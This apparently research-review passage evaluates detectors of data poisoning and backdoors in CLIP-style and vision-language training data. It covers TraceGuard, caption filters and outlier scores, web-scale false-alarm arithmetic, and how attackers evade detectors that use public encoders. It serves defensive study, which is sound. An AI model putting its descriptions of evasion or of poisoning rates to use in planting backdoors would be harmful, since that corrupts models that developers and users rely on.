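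Increasing the number of neighbours, k, from 16 to 256 brought all three scores back to almost 100%. A batch of 2,048 images with 10% poison contains about 205 poisoned images, so the 256th neighbour of any of them has to be clean. At the usual low poison rates, performance was stable for k between 16 and 256, so a large k is the safer default for a defender who doesn't know the poison rate.

Rarity can't be the only reason the method works. At a rate of 5%, a batch of that size has about 100 poisoned images, and the 16 nearest neighbours of each are probably poisoned too, yet k-distance ranked every poisoned image above every clean one. The poisoned images must have been further from one another than clean images usually are from their neighbours. But Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman warn that at high poison rates, images with the same patch can cluster tightly during training on images alone.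 The distance between poisoned images may therefore depend on how the developer trains the model.

Huang and colleagues argue that poisoning 5% of a web-scale dataset would be too expensive to be realistic. That is probably right for the whole dataset, but outlier detection depends on the share of poison within each batch. If a developer screened one website at a time, an attacker who controlled a site could fill batches almost entirely with poison, and the clean images would be the outliers. Batches therefore have to be random samples of everything collected.

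### The need for a trained model

To protect a large model with this method, a developer first has to train a smaller one on the same suspect data. For CC3M this took about 100 GPU hours per attack, and the compute required grows with the dataset.

The smaller model must also learn the backdoor for its embeddings to reveal it, and Carlini and Terzis found that small models are harder to backdoor. ResNet-50 is large enough for the triggers tested here, but a developer who trained a very small detector to save compute might see no outliers and then train a large model that learns the backdoor. The same could happen with a trigger that ResNet-50 doesn't learn. Huang and colleagues obtained the near-perfect AUC figures on attacks they had tuned to succeed. Li and colleagues later measured a much lower recall for the method, averaging 7.4% over 19 attacks.

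## Can comparing images with their captions expose poison?

A frozen encoder can often detect a caption that doesn't fit its image, so a developer can find crude poison without first training a model on the suspect data. Poison with a plausible caption passes that test. The newer TraceGuard filter compares each image-caption pair with similar pairs in the dataset, and it found almost all the poison in most of its tests. But it also deletes data from datasets that contain no poison, and its results depend heavily on the encoder.

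### The similarity of an image to its own caption

Yang, He and colleagues (2022) proposed an early filter of this kind in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They first poisoned an image search model by adding 125 pairs (0.08% of the data) that matched captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes. A search for sheep then typically returned an aeroplane in about second place.

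To find the poison, they computed the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between each image and its caption with a public CLIP model. Clean pairs centred on a distance of about 0.75 and poisoned pairs on about 0.85, so they deleted every pair above 0.80. In a model trained on the remaining pairs, the highest-ranked aeroplane fell to about 49th place, roughly where it had been before the attack.

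Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off by labelling a random sample of pairs by hand. At their poison rate, a sample of 1,000 pairs would contain less than one poisoned pair on average, so in practice the defender would have to set the cut-off from clean pairs. A distance of 0.80 corresponds to a similarity of 0.20, which is looser than LAION's cut-off of 0.28. The two filters use different CLIP models, so the numbers aren't exactly comparable, but LAION's filter would probably have removed most of this poison.

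Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their filter works because their attack mismatches images and texts. In *When Modalities Fail to Tango*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested caption similarity on nine backdoor attacks, each with 0.5% of CC3M poisoned. The AUC was above 99% for seven of them but only 79% for an attack that keeps labels consistent with the pictures. Even the easily detected attacks included a few poisoned pairs with fairly high similarity, and many clean web captions describe their pictures badly. A threshold that caught every poisoned pair would therefore also have flagged 46% of the clean ones on average.

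Caption similarity fails completely on some clean-label poison. Li and colleagues, who developed TraceGuard, used caption similarity to delete about 5% of a dataset poisoned with Shadowcast, the attack that gives a fuel light the embedding of an engine light, but this removed none of the poison. The altered pictures matched their captions slightly less well than clean pictures, but the difference was small compared with the ordinary variation among clean pairs.

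### Questions about the picture

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *VDC*, replace the similarity score with questions to a vision-language model. Their method works on one image and label at a time:

1. A language model writes four to six questions based on the label. For "airplane", one question is whether the object is designed for flying in the air. The method adds two general requests, such as one for a brief description of the image.
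2. The vision-language model answers the questions by looking at the picture.
3. Software checks the yes-or-no answers, and a language model judges whether the general answers fit the label.
4. If fewer than half of the answers fit, the method discards the image.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 9% of the images poisoned and mislabelled. Across six kinds of trigger, the method caught 99.9% of the poisoned images and flagged 2.75% of the clean ones. The false positive rate was identical for all six because the answers about a clean image don't depend on what the attacker did to other images. After training on the remaining images, the average attack success rate fell from 98% to under 2%.

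The method doesn't rely on detecting a trigger, so it should handle new triggers well as long as the label is wrong. Zhu and colleagues state that it isn't suitable for clean-label attacks. It also did much worse when Li and colleagues applied it to captions instead of class labels, usually flagging about 31% of the clean pairs in samples from CC3M. Web captions often mention names, places and moods that nobody could confirm from the picture, which probably explains many of these false alarms.

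### Poisoned captions that resemble one another

A backdoor attacker who wants many pictures to mean "banana" needs many captions about bananas. Chen and colleagues use this in a detector called CASCADE. An image-captioning model first predicts the text embedding t̂ that would suit the picture's embedding x. If t is the embedding of the actual caption, the mismatch score is

Δ = |cos(x, t̂) − cos(x, t)|

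CASCADE treats the 100 image-caption pairs with the highest scores as probable poison and accepts the pairs that clearly match as clean. It then compares the captions of the uncertain pairs with those of the 100, and counts a pair as poisoned if its caption is close to theirs. Over the same nine attacks, CASCADE could catch every poisoned pair while flagging 5.8% of the clean ones, compared with 46% for caption similarity.

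Chen and colleagues also prove a limit on the share of poisoned pairs that CASCADE will clear by mistake. The proof assumes that the remaining poison is statistically interchangeable with the first 100 pairs. This is doubtful, because CASCADE picks those pairs for being the most badly mismatched. If the dataset contains no poison, the 100 pairs are just bad captions, and CASCADE searches for more like them.

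### TraceGuard's premise

TraceGuard is meant to find poison even when every pair looks plausible. Li and colleagues reason that a small poison set can change a model only if its examples push training in a shared direction. Consider one linear layer of the model. Let h_i be the layer's input for example i and δ_i the gradient of the training loss at its output. The gradient g_i that example i contributes to the layer's weights is then the product of the two, and for any two examples

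⟨g_i, g_j⟩ = ⟨h_i, h_j⟩ · ⟨δ_i, δ_j⟩

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product, which is large and positive when two vectors point the same way. Poisoned examples with the same target change the output in similar ways, so the second factor tends to be positive. If the examples also have similar inputs, their effects on the weights add up instead of cancelling.

A defender who hasn't trained the model can't compute these gradients. TraceGuard instead looks for patterns that such examples might leave in the embeddings of a frozen CLIP model and in the wording of the captions. The mathematics doesn't guarantee that these patterns will be visible, and Li and colleagues present the claim that they will be as a prediction to test.

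The TraceGuard paper tested five attacks at different strengths while keeping the amount of poison the same. The weakest version of Shadowcast succeeded 10% of the time, the middle one 55% and the full attack 97%. As the attacks grew stronger, TraceGuard's measurements of the poison moved further from those of clean data. With a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, the best single measurement caught between 28% and 100% of the poison from the full attacks, while caption similarity caught at most 13%.

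### Six measurements

Let x_i and y_i be the embeddings of image i and its caption, and N_x(i) the k examples whose images are most similar to image i. TraceGuard uses k = 10. Neighbour support from image to text is

S(i) = (1/k) Σ_{j ∈ N_x(i)} cos(y_i, y_j)

A low value means that similar pictures have different captions. A second, reverse measurement averages the image similarities of the examples with the most similar captions.

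Neighbour disagreement compares two short walks through the dataset. One goes from an example to its image neighbours and then to their caption neighbours, and the other takes the two steps in the opposite order:

D(i) = ‖(P_x P_y)_i − (P_y P_x)_i‖₂

Row i of the matrix P_x holds the weights of example i's image neighbours, and row i of P_y holds the weights of its caption neighbours. Each row sums to 1. D(i) is large if the two walks end in different places.

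Suppose a dataset has three clean pictures of engine lights (E1 to E3), three of fuel lights (F1 to F3), and one Shadowcast example. The Shadowcast image is encoded like an engine light, but its caption mentions low fuel. Let k = 2, and suppose each clean example's neighbours are the other two in its group. The poisoned example's nearest images are E1 and E2, and its nearest captions are those of F1 and F2. If its caption has cosine similarities of 0.6 and 0.7 with the captions of E1 and E2, its image-to-text support is 0.65, while a clean engine light might score 0.9. With equal weights, the two walks from the poisoned example end as follows.

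| Walk | E1 | E2 | E3 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image, then caption | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Caption, then image | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The squared differences add up to 0.75, so D is about 0.87. For a clean example, both walks stay within its group and give the same shares, so D is 0.

The other three measurements are:

- **Support gap.** How much less similar an example is to its neighbours in the other kind of data. The poisoned picture is very close to E1 and E2, but its caption is not close to theirs.
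- **Phrase frequency.** The share of the dataset that contains the example's most common short phrase.
- **Erasure gain.** The largest rise in image-to-text support from deleting one phrase in the caption.

### Choosing what to delete

TraceGuard converts each measurement to a percentile and uses the percentiles to build five rankings. The first combines the two kinds of neighbour support, and the second uses neighbour disagreement alone. The third uses the higher of the percentiles for erasure gain and phrase frequency, and the fourth uses the higher of those for erasure gain and the support gap. The fifth uses each example's highest percentile across all six measurements. The count a_i is the number of these rankings that place example i in their top 10%.

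Next, it selects the ranking whose top examples have the highest counts, and decides how far down that ranking to go. For each of eleven fractions p, from 1% to 70% of the dataset, it computes the contrast c, which is the average count inside the top fraction minus the average outside. It selects the fraction that maximises

p · (c − 2)

among those with a contrast of at least 1. If c were 3.5 for the top 5%, 3.0 for the top 10% and 2.2 for the top 20%, the results would be 0.075, 0.10 and 0.04, and TraceGuard would select 10%.

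A final step may replace this selection. TraceGuard looks for phrases that are common among the selected examples but rare in the dataset, and forms a new set from every example that contains them. If it finds no such phrases, it looks for a small group at the top of a ranking whose values are much more extreme than those of the examples just below. It deletes whichever new set has the highest contrast, or the original selection if none qualifies.

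Keeping the rankings separate makes the defense much more effective. When Li and colleagues instead averaged all six percentiles and deleted the same number of examples, five attacks still succeeded 24% to 100% of the time. With the full method, those attacks succeeded at most 3.2% of the time.

### Results on 19 attacks

Li and colleagues tested the filters in 19 settings: eight in which a model learns to match images and texts, nine in which a vision-language model is trained further, and two that use attacks originally designed for image encoders. Many of the datasets were samples of 100,000 pairs from CC3M. The table shows the share of poison that each filter removed in six settings, followed by averages for all 19.

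| Attack | Caption similarity | VDC | TraceGuard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Backdoor with a patch | 97.4% | 98.4% | 100% |
| One photograph misclassified | 100% | 32.0% | 100% |
| ToxicTextCLIP | 93.7% | 93.8% | 91.3% |
| BadCLIP++ | 26.3% | 89.7% | 100% |
| Shadowcast | 0% | 14.0% | 100% |
| MP-Nav | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Average recall, 19 settings | 36.5% | 46.9% | 98.4% |
| Average false positive rate | 4.6% | 23.0% | 5.4% |

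BadCLIP++ is a backdoor designed to be hard to notice and hard to remove. *BadCLIP++* (2026) reports almost perfect success with 0.3% of the data poisoned, in tests against nineteen defences. MP-Nav is an attack similar to Shadowcast, but with more carefully chosen concepts and images. Against both Shadowcast and MP-Nav, VDC flagged a smaller share of the poisoned pairs than of the clean ones, so deleting the same number of pairs at random would have removed more poison.

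After retraining on the filtered data, attacks succeeded at most 10% of the time in 17 of the 19 settings. Two of those 17 results are weak evidence that filtering helps, because the attacks succeeded only 0.02% and 4.4% of the time without a defence. The patch backdoor result is also weak evidence, because the reported figures suggest only eight attempts. The change in success was 37.5 percentage points, and the figures for most defences against that attack differ by multiples of 12.5.

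For three attacks, Li and colleagues checked whether deleting the same number of examples, chosen in other ways, would have worked as well. One attack, a text-guided backdoor, combines an ordinary word with faint changes to the picture. BadCLIP is the predecessor of BadCLIP++. The table gives the average attack success rate over three training runs.

| Examples deleted | Text-guided | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
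|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 34.4% | 67.2% | 88.7% |
| Random | 28.4% | 57.5% | 88.8% |
| Chosen by similarity and density | 26.8% | 62.0% | 87.9% |
| Chosen by TraceGuard | 1.6% | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| All the poison and nothing else | 1.3% | 0.1% | 5.6% |

This is the best evidence for TraceGuard, because it shows that the choice of examples, rather than the loss of data, stopped the attacks. It is less clear that the choice works for the reason Li and colleagues give. On the text-guided backdoor, the six measurements correlated weakly or not at all with estimates of how much each example strengthened the attack.

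Filtering also lowered ordinary performance, by 19 percentage points on Shadowcast and 14 on MP-Nav. Deleting only the poison led to a similar fall, so false alarms were not the cause. Poisoned pairs with correct captions may have been useful training data for the concepts in these tests.

### Why 91% recall did not stop ToxicTextCLIP

TraceGuard failed most clearly against ToxicTextCLIP, which worked as well as before even after the filter removed about 91% of its poison. One likely reason is that the attack's captions are unusually effective. *ToxicTextCLIP* reports that they raised the success rate on CC3M to 95.8%, compared with 62.5% for the earlier attack by Yang and colleagues.

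Deleting clean data may have made the attack more successful. In a separate set of runs, Li and colleagues deleted clean examples at random, and the attack's success rose from 81% to 94%. Deleting everything that TraceGuard had flagged, instead of only the poison it had found, raised success from 79% to 92%. Each figure comes from one training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

Filtering by simple caption similarity removed 94% of the same poison and lowered the attack's success by 46 percentage points. A developer could run both filters, but that would produce more false alarms.

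### Clean datasets, rare poison and other encoders

TraceGuard always deletes some examples. If no fraction reaches the minimum contrast, it deletes the top 1%. On three datasets without poison, each from a single source, it deleted between 5% and 10% of the examples. On an equal mixture of four sources, it deleted 20%, including 41% of the examples from CC3M but only 6% of those from one part of COCO, a set of photographs with captions written by paid annotators. A web crawl is also a mixture, so the 20% figure is probably more relevant. Such uneven deletion could change what a model learns about whole subjects.

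Li and colleagues tested TraceGuard against BadCLIP++ at several poison rates. At a very high rate of 20%, it deleted almost exactly 20% of the data and found all the poison. At each of the four rates they tested between zero and 5%, it deleted 10% of the data but found none of the poison.

Low rates can't be the whole explanation, because TraceGuard found all the BadCLIP++ poison in the main test at a rate of about 0.3%. It also found all of it when the dataset contained one other attack, but almost none when there were three others. The method's final step, which searches for sharp drops in the measurements, may be responsible. TraceGuard relies on a drop in one measurement to detect BadCLIP++, and without this search, the attack's success rate after filtering was 88% instead of 3%. A small change in the surrounding data could hide the drop and cause TraceGuard to miss nearly all the poison.

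The choice of encoder matters even more. The main results all come from one version of CLIP, ViT-B/32, but Li and colleagues repeated the detection tests with four other encoders and the same settings. The numbers below are their results averaged over the 19 attacks.

| Encoder | Average recall |
|---|---:|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (default) | 98% |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 72% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 67% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 | 63% |
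| SigLIP Base | 28% |

Which alternative encoder does worst depends on the attack. OpenCLIP found all the MP-Nav poison, while the other three found none. For the C² Attack, a backdoor that exploits confusion between concepts, ViT-B/16 found almost all the poison and ResNet-50 found none. Li and colleagues used the same settings for every attack and looked at the poison labels only to score the results. But such a large drop suggests that the design works better with the default encoder and these 19 attacks than it would with new ones, so a recall of 98% on an unfamiliar attack would be surprising.

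Li and colleagues also tested attackers who know how TraceGuard works, with mixed results that a later section describes.

### The conflict over outlier scores

The same comparison included the outlier method of Huang and colleagues. Its average recall was 7.4% and its false positive rate was 3.8%, so it did only a little better than chance. In their own tests with ResNet-50, Huang and colleagues had reported AUCs of 97% or more on all ten attacks.

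Differences between the attacks explain little of this. Many of the 19 settings involve further training of vision-language models, which the outlier method was not designed for, but the patch backdoor and the attack on a single photograph appear in both papers. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the outlier method flagged 4.8% of the patch poison and 5.0% of the clean data, so it did no better than random selection. It flagged nothing in the tests of the single-photograph attack, ToxicTextCLIP and one other attack.

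The threshold can't explain the patch result either. With an AUC of 99.9%, the most suspicious 5% of the data would have contained nearly all the poison. The poison rate is also an unlikely cause, since Huang and colleagues reliably detected the patch at every rate from 0.01% to 5%.

The most likely cause is the encoder, since the outlier method relies on a model that has learned the backdoor. Li and colleagues say in their appendix that they used official implementations and recommended settings where these existed, but they don't name the encoder or threshold for this method. If they used a public CLIP model that had never seen the poison, the method would find almost nothing in its embeddings. Using such a model would fit their assumption that the defender screens the data before any training. If they did train a model on each dataset, 100,000 pairs may have been too few to produce useful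 embeddings.

An independent test supports the original results. Chen and colleagues, who were promoting a rival detector and so had no reason to favor this one, ran its official code on their nine attacks and obtained an average AUC of 93%. Two of the attacks were also among the 19. Chen and colleagues obtained AUCs of 94% for BadCLIP and 97% for the attack by Yang and colleagues, whereas Li and colleagues report recalls of 13% and 0.4%. Filtering by outlier score and retraining reduced the average attack success rate from 80% to 3.7%.

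Their figures contain an error, however. For the patch attack, they report that the outlier method could catch every poisoned pair while flagging 2.1% of the clean ones. That would require an AUC of at least 97.9%, but they report 95.3%. The figures for a blended trigger conflict in the same way. Their models also classified almost 60% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with about 17% for those of Huang and colleagues, so they probably started from an already trained CLIP model. Despite these problems, the reduction in attack success after retraining is hard to reconcile with a method that finds only 7% of the poison. The 7% figure probably comes from using the outlier method with an unsuitable encoder, and Li and colleagues could settle this by naming the encoder they used.

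## Can screening scale to billions of images and to new attack types?

Errors are a bigger obstacle to screening billions of images than computing power, at least for a detector that uses a frozen encoder. At realistic poison rates, nearly every image the detector flags is clean, and the small share of poisoned images it misses may be enough for the attack to work. Detecting a new type of attack usually requires obtaining examples of it first.

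### False alarms at realistic poison rates

If π is the poison rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

The table shows what a detector with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag in a billion images at three poison rates. The first is an even mixture of poisoned and clean images. The second is the rate at which Carlini and Terzis planted a patch backdoor in CC3M, and the third is the rate for each target photograph in the test on LAION-400M.

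| Poison rate | Poisoned images | Poisoned and flagged | Clean and flagged | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 500 million | 495 million | 5 million | 99% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 99,000 | 10 million | 1% |
| 0.00025% | 2,500 | 2,475 | 10 million | 0.025% |

The detector is equally accurate in all three rows. At the lowest rate, it flags about 4,000 clean images for each poisoned one. Gupta and Passerone's three large tests all used equal numbers of clean and poisoned images, as in the top row, so a detector with 99% accuracy in those tests could still have a precision of 1% or less on the web.

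Published error rates give similar results. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, by Huang and colleagues, reports the false positive rate of DAO, an outlier score, at the threshold that catches 95% of the poisoned images. The next table applies those rates, and TraceGuard's average rates over 19 attacks, to a billion images, 100,000 of them poisoned.

| Detector and attack | Recall | False positive rate | Clean images flagged | Precision |
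|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DAO, one photograph misclassified | 95% | 0.06% | 0.6 million | 14% |
| DAO, patch | 95% | 0.28% | 2.8 million | 3.3% |
| DAO, clean-label patch | 95% | 11.45% | 114 million | 0.08% |
| TraceGuard, average | 98.4% | 5.4% | 54 million | 0.18% |

A precision of 1% is still 100 times the 0.01% poison rate, so the flagged images could serve as a shortlist for a slower check. If a second detector had the same error rates as the one in the first table and made its mistakes independently, both would flag about 98,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean images, for a precision of about 50%. But two detectors that use the same embeddings will probably make many of the same mistakes. Human review isn't a good second check either, because 10 million images would take about 14,000 hours at five seconds each, and the annotators in the test that *SAGE* cites missed most clean-label poison.

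### How many clean images a test needs

A detector that flags none of n clean test images may still have a false positive rate above zero. With 95% confidence, the rate is below

1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A detector that flags none of 500 clean images could still have a false positive rate as high as 0.6%, which would mean six million false alarms in a billion images. Gupta and Passerone's largest test used 70,000 clean images. The text of their paper doesn't give the number their detector flagged, but if it was zero, the false positive rate would be below about 0.0043%, or 43,000 false alarms in a billion images. That limit would apply only to similar pictures of faces, because all 70,000 images were of faces.

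If 0.01% of images are poisoned, a detector's false positive rate must be no higher than about 0.01% for at least half of the images it flags to be poisoned. Confirming a rate that low requires testing about 30,000 clean images without a false alarm. If 0.00025% of images are poisoned, the test requires about 1.2 million clean images.

A developer can find out whether a detector raises too many false alarms by running it on a random sample of the crawl, without certified clean images. If the detector flags 1% of a million sampled images, and at most 0.01% of the sample is poisoned, then at least 99% of the flagged images are clean. Testing on the same kinds of images the detector will screen matters because thresholds set on one collection often fail on another. The check would mislead only if poison were far more common than expected.

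### Is clean data cheap to lose?

Low precision is tolerable if the developer can do without the clean images that screening wrongly flags. Ten million images are 1% of a billion, and ordinary curation discards much more. LAION's caption filter rejected about 90% of candidate images, and deleting 10% of CC3M barely changed ImageNet accuracy.

However, a filtered model can keep its ImageNet accuracy and still get worse at classifying other kinds of pictures. Huang and colleagues also trained a linear classifier on the filtered models' embeddings for each of seven image collections. For six of eight attacks, the average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. When the attack used three triggers and a single target, filtering lowered the average from 57.3% to 54.2%, and accuracy on Food101, a collection of food photographs, from 54.4% to 47.1%. The same model's accuracy at classifying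 ImageNet pictures by comparing them with captions didn't fall. Each figure apparently comes from a single model, so chance may explain part of the drop.

The damage depends on which images the detector flags by mistake. Losing a random 1% of every subject would hardly matter, but the same 10 million false alarms could remove every picture of 10,000 subjects that have 1,000 pictures each. Methods that look for unusual images are more likely to cause this kind of loss. Li and colleagues report that, on clean data from CC3M, TraceGuard deleted 5% of the examples overall but 43% of those that ranked in the most suspicious tenth on three or more of its six measurements. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning from earlier research on LAION-400M that filters applied without careful analysis are likely to "censor and erase marginalized experiences".

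Developers can look for such losses by grouping the images and comparing the share flagged in each group. *Scaling Taxonomy-Free Image Labeling with Generative AI* (2026) describes a system that sorts billions of images into clusters averaging 2,000 images, then has a vision-language model describe the images nearest to each cluster's centre. If a detector flagged most of one cluster, the cluster could be a rare subject or a large group of poisoned images, and a person could check by looking at a few of its images. A few poisoned images scattered across many clusters would not stand out in this comparison.

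### How much poison is left

Whether an attack survives screening depends on the number of poisoned images that remain, which is the original number multiplied by (1 − recall).

| Poisoned images before screening | Left at 90% recall | Left at 97.5% | Left at 99% | Left at 99.9% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2,500 | 250 | 63 | 25 | 3 |
| 40,000 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 400 | 40 |
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 100 |

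The middle row is about 0.01% of LAION-400M, the share an attacker could have controlled for $60 a year. A detector with 97.5% recall would leave 1,000 poisoned images, the number Carlini and colleagues used for each target photograph when they changed the classification of 60% of their targets. To leave fewer than 300, the number that was enough for a patch backdoor in CC3M, a detector would need recall above 99.25%.

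When poisoned images are very rare, screening is less precise, but high recall is also less necessary. If the patch backdoor needs 300 poisoned images in a dataset of that size, 90% recall on 2,500 would leave only 250, too few for it to work. Attacks that need fewer images could still work. ToxicTextCLIP still worked in the TraceGuard test where the published percentages are consistent with 78 of 900 poisoned examples remaining.

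An attacker can also compensate for a good detector by adding more poison. At 99% recall, the attacker would have to place 30,000 patched images for 300 to go undetected, and could still have done so in LAION-400M for $60 a year.

These calculations assume that the detector misses a similar share of the poisoned images in every attack. A detector that caught all the poisoned images from 49 attacks and none from the fiftieth would average 98% recall but leave the fiftieth attack at full strength. Protection therefore depends on the detector's recall for the attack actually in the dataset, and the developer doesn't know which attack that is.

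### Computing time with a frozen encoder

For a detector that uses a frozen encoder, most of the computation goes into embedding the images. *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images* (2026) gives the speed of several encoders on a single consumer graphics card. At those speeds, embedding all 5.85 billion images in LAION-5B on one such card would take between four months and almost five years.

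| Encoder | Images per second | Time for 5.85 billion images |
|---|---:|---:|
| SigLIP | 592 | 114 days |
| CLIP | 134 | 1.4 years |
| DINOv3 | 65 | 2.9 years |
| DINOv2 | 40 | 4.6 years |

The work divides easily between machines, so 100 such cards could compute the CLIP embeddings in about five days. Downloading and decoding the images would take extra time.

Developers often already compute embeddings to select their training data. *DINOv3* (2025) used embeddings to cluster about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts and to find images similar to those in trusted collections. Reusing such embeddings for screening would avoid most of the computation, but a classifier works only with embeddings from the encoder it was trained on. The best encoder for selecting data may also be poor at detecting poison, since models trained on images alone tend to retain less information about superficial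 changes.

Old embeddings also can't reveal images that were replaced after the embeddings were computed, so a developer who downloads images from a list of links has to embed the downloaded files. Comparing the new embeddings with the old ones would identify changed images, but discarding them all would remove nearly half of LAION-400M.

Storing embeddings for billions of images is manageable. *Prior Distribution and Model Confidence* (2025) gives the size of a DINOv2 embedding of 768 numbers as about 3 KB, so 5.85 billion of them would fill about 18 terabytes. Running the classifier on stored embeddings adds very little computation. A support vector machine trained on 500 images compares each new embedding with at most 500 others, which a modern GPU could do for the whole dataset in minutes if it could read the embeddings fast enough. A developer who keeps the embeddings can therefore screen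 every image again with an updated classifier with little computation.

### Outlier scores and neighbour search

Huang and colleagues scored their 2.3 million pairs in about 15 minutes on four A100 GPUs. They compare images only within random batches, so the time should grow in proportion to the dataset. Scoring 5.85 billion pairs would take about 26 days on the same four GPUs and could take about a day on 100.

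The 15 minutes appear to include computing the embeddings but not training the CLIP model that produces them, which took 100 GPU hours, roughly a hundred times as much computing. Training on Conceptual 12M, which has about four times as many pairs as CC3M, took 400 GPU hours. At the same rate per pair, training on LAION-5B would take about 250,000 GPU hours, more than the 150,000 that Shan and colleagues give for the first version of Stable Diffusion. Making fewer passes through the data would take less computing, but the model might then not learn the backdoor.

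Training the small model on a random sample and then using it to score the whole dataset would take less compute. A sample of 12 million pairs would contain about 1,200 poisoned ones at a poison rate of 0.01%, probably enough for the model to learn a patch backdoor. At 0.00025% it would contain only 30. The sample has the same poison rate as the full dataset but far fewer poisoned images, so the small model could fail to learn a backdoor that the large model would learn. Huang and colleagues always scored the same dataset they had trained on, so they didn't test this approach.

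DAO also detected some attacks less well on larger datasets. On Conceptual 12M, its AUC was still 99.5% for the ordinary patch but fell to 89.7% for the clean-label patch, from 97.1% on CC3M. On RedCaps, a collection of captioned Reddit pictures, the two figures were 93.8% and 89.1%. The kind of data may matter more than its size here, but neither dataset is close to a billion images.

Comparing every pair of images is impractical with billions of images, so methods that need each image's nearest neighbours in the whole dataset use an index, a data structure that finds approximate neighbours without examining every image. Lu, Yin and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ScaleGANN* that indexing 100 million LAION embeddings with four V100 GPUs takes about 1.9 hours and costs at most $11. An older method that uses only CPUs took 17 hours and would have cost at least $67.

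If time and cost grew in proportion to the dataset, building an index of LAION-5B would take about five days and cost about $650. This is probably too optimistic, because on another collection, with smaller vectors, the whole process took 15 times as long for ten times as many vectors (a billion instead of 100 million). Lu and colleagues attribute part of the extra time to slow disk operations. The estimate also leaves out the searches, one for each image.

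TraceGuard requires much more computation per example, including embedding several shortened versions of each caption. On its largest dataset, of about 592,000 examples, computing the embeddings and initial scores took between 79 and 107 minutes, depending on the encoder, and choosing what to delete took about two hours more. At that rate on the same hardware, the first stage alone would take one and a half to two years for 5.85 billion pairs, though adding machines would shorten this. Li and colleagues found no sign that the time grew with the square of the number of examples, but they didn't test anything close to web scale.

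Splitting the data into clusters first can reduce the computation needed for a neighbour search, because most of an image's neighbours will be in its own cluster. It doesn't suit outlier scoring in small batches, because each batch has to be a random sample of the whole dataset.

### Retraining for a new attack

When researchers publish a new attack, a developer can make a few hundred examples of it, add them to the detector's training data and retrain the classifier. This takes little computing if the embeddings are already stored. The developer then has to measure the false positive rate again and check that the detector still recognises the old attacks, because retraining moves the decision boundary for every image.

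If the embeddings contain no consistent trace of the new attack, the developer has to embed the whole dataset again with a different encoder. A secret attack method is a harder problem, because developers can't make examples of it to train a detector. By the time someone discovers the attack, developers may already have trained models on the poisoned data, and an improved detector will protect only later models.

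### Adding a detector for each attack

In the ensemble that Gupta and Passerone propose, every added detector would bring its own false alarms. If k detectors each flag a share f of clean images, make their mistakes independently and can each discard an image alone, the combined false positive rate is

1 − (1 − f)^k

If each detector wrongly flags 1% of clean images and their errors are independent, the share of clean images flagged by at least one detector is 4.9% with five detectors, 18% with twenty and 63% with a hundred. Twenty detectors would flag about 182 million of a billion clean images.

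To keep the combined false positive rate at 1%, each of the twenty detectors could flag only about 0.05% of clean images. Confirming that rate for one detector would require about 6,000 clean test images without a false alarm. A stricter threshold also lowers recall. If the scores of clean and poisoned images follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with 99% recall at a 1% false positive rate would have about 91% recall at 0.05%. It would then miss about 3,400 of 40,000 poisoned images instead of 400, though the other detectors might catch some of them.

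The detectors would probably not be independent, because they would all use the same embeddings. If they mostly flagged the same clean images, the total would be well below 18%. But they might then also recognise the same attacks, so adding more detectors would catch few additional ones.

No published work appears to test such an ensemble on poisoned web data. The closest evidence is TraceGuard, which combines several measurements but deletes only one group of suspicious examples, because merging groups could add unrelated clean examples to the deletions.

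This limits false alarms, but it can also miss a whole attack. Li and colleagues put 300 examples of the ordinary patch backdoor and 300 of BadCLIP++ into a dataset of 100,000. TraceGuard found all of the BadCLIP++ poison but less than 5% of the patch poison, although it finds all the patch poison when that is the only attack. With two more attacks in the dataset, it found the patch poison but missed BadCLIP++. A web crawl could easily contain poison from several unrelated attackers. Running the filter again on the remaining data might find an attack it missed, but TraceGuard deletes some data on every run, even if no poison is left.

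### One-class detection

A one-class detector needs no examples of a new attack, but how many of that attack's images it will catch is unpredictable. The closest available test is of A4D, a detector that Krakover and colleagues fitted to clean images. It performed worst on attacks against ConvNeXt-Tiny. If the scores for clean and attacked images in that case follow bell curves of equal width, A4D's AUCs imply that it would catch about 52% of the PGD images at a 1% false positive rate, but only 3% of the Carlini-Wagner images. The test used adversarial examples, not images known to poison a model.

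Developers also have to keep the definition of a clean image up to date. New cameras, file formats and image generators change what harmless web images look like, and a one-class detector fitted to older images may flag the new ones. A developer can notice this by tracking the share of images flagged in each new crawl. A sudden rise from 1% to 3% would almost certainly come from a change in ordinary images, because poisoning another 2% of a web crawl would cost far more than any known attack.

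## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

An attacker who plans for a detector can make it perform far worse than it does in ordinary tests, even those that use attacks that are new to it. Few studies of image screening measure this. In the best test on real poison, hiding the poison from the detector made two attacks nearly harmless, but a third still worked.

### Why a public encoder is a fixed target

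If a detector uses a frozen public encoder such as CLIP or ImageBind, an attacker can download it and compute the same embeddings as the developer. The attacker can then test pictures repeatedly and post only those that seem likely to pass. The developer can keep the final classifier secret, but this offers limited protection, because an attacker can train a similar one on a few hundred labelled images. The developer's main advantage is choosing the encoder after the attacker has posted the images, though the attacker has only a few popular encoders to guess from.

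A detector that does well on unseen attacks may still fail against an attacker who plans around it, because nobody made the images in those tests to evade it. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the possible versions of an attack. Its recall on a random selection is 95%, but an attacker who can test each version before posting will post only those in the other 5%, where recall is zero.

### High accuracy without robustness

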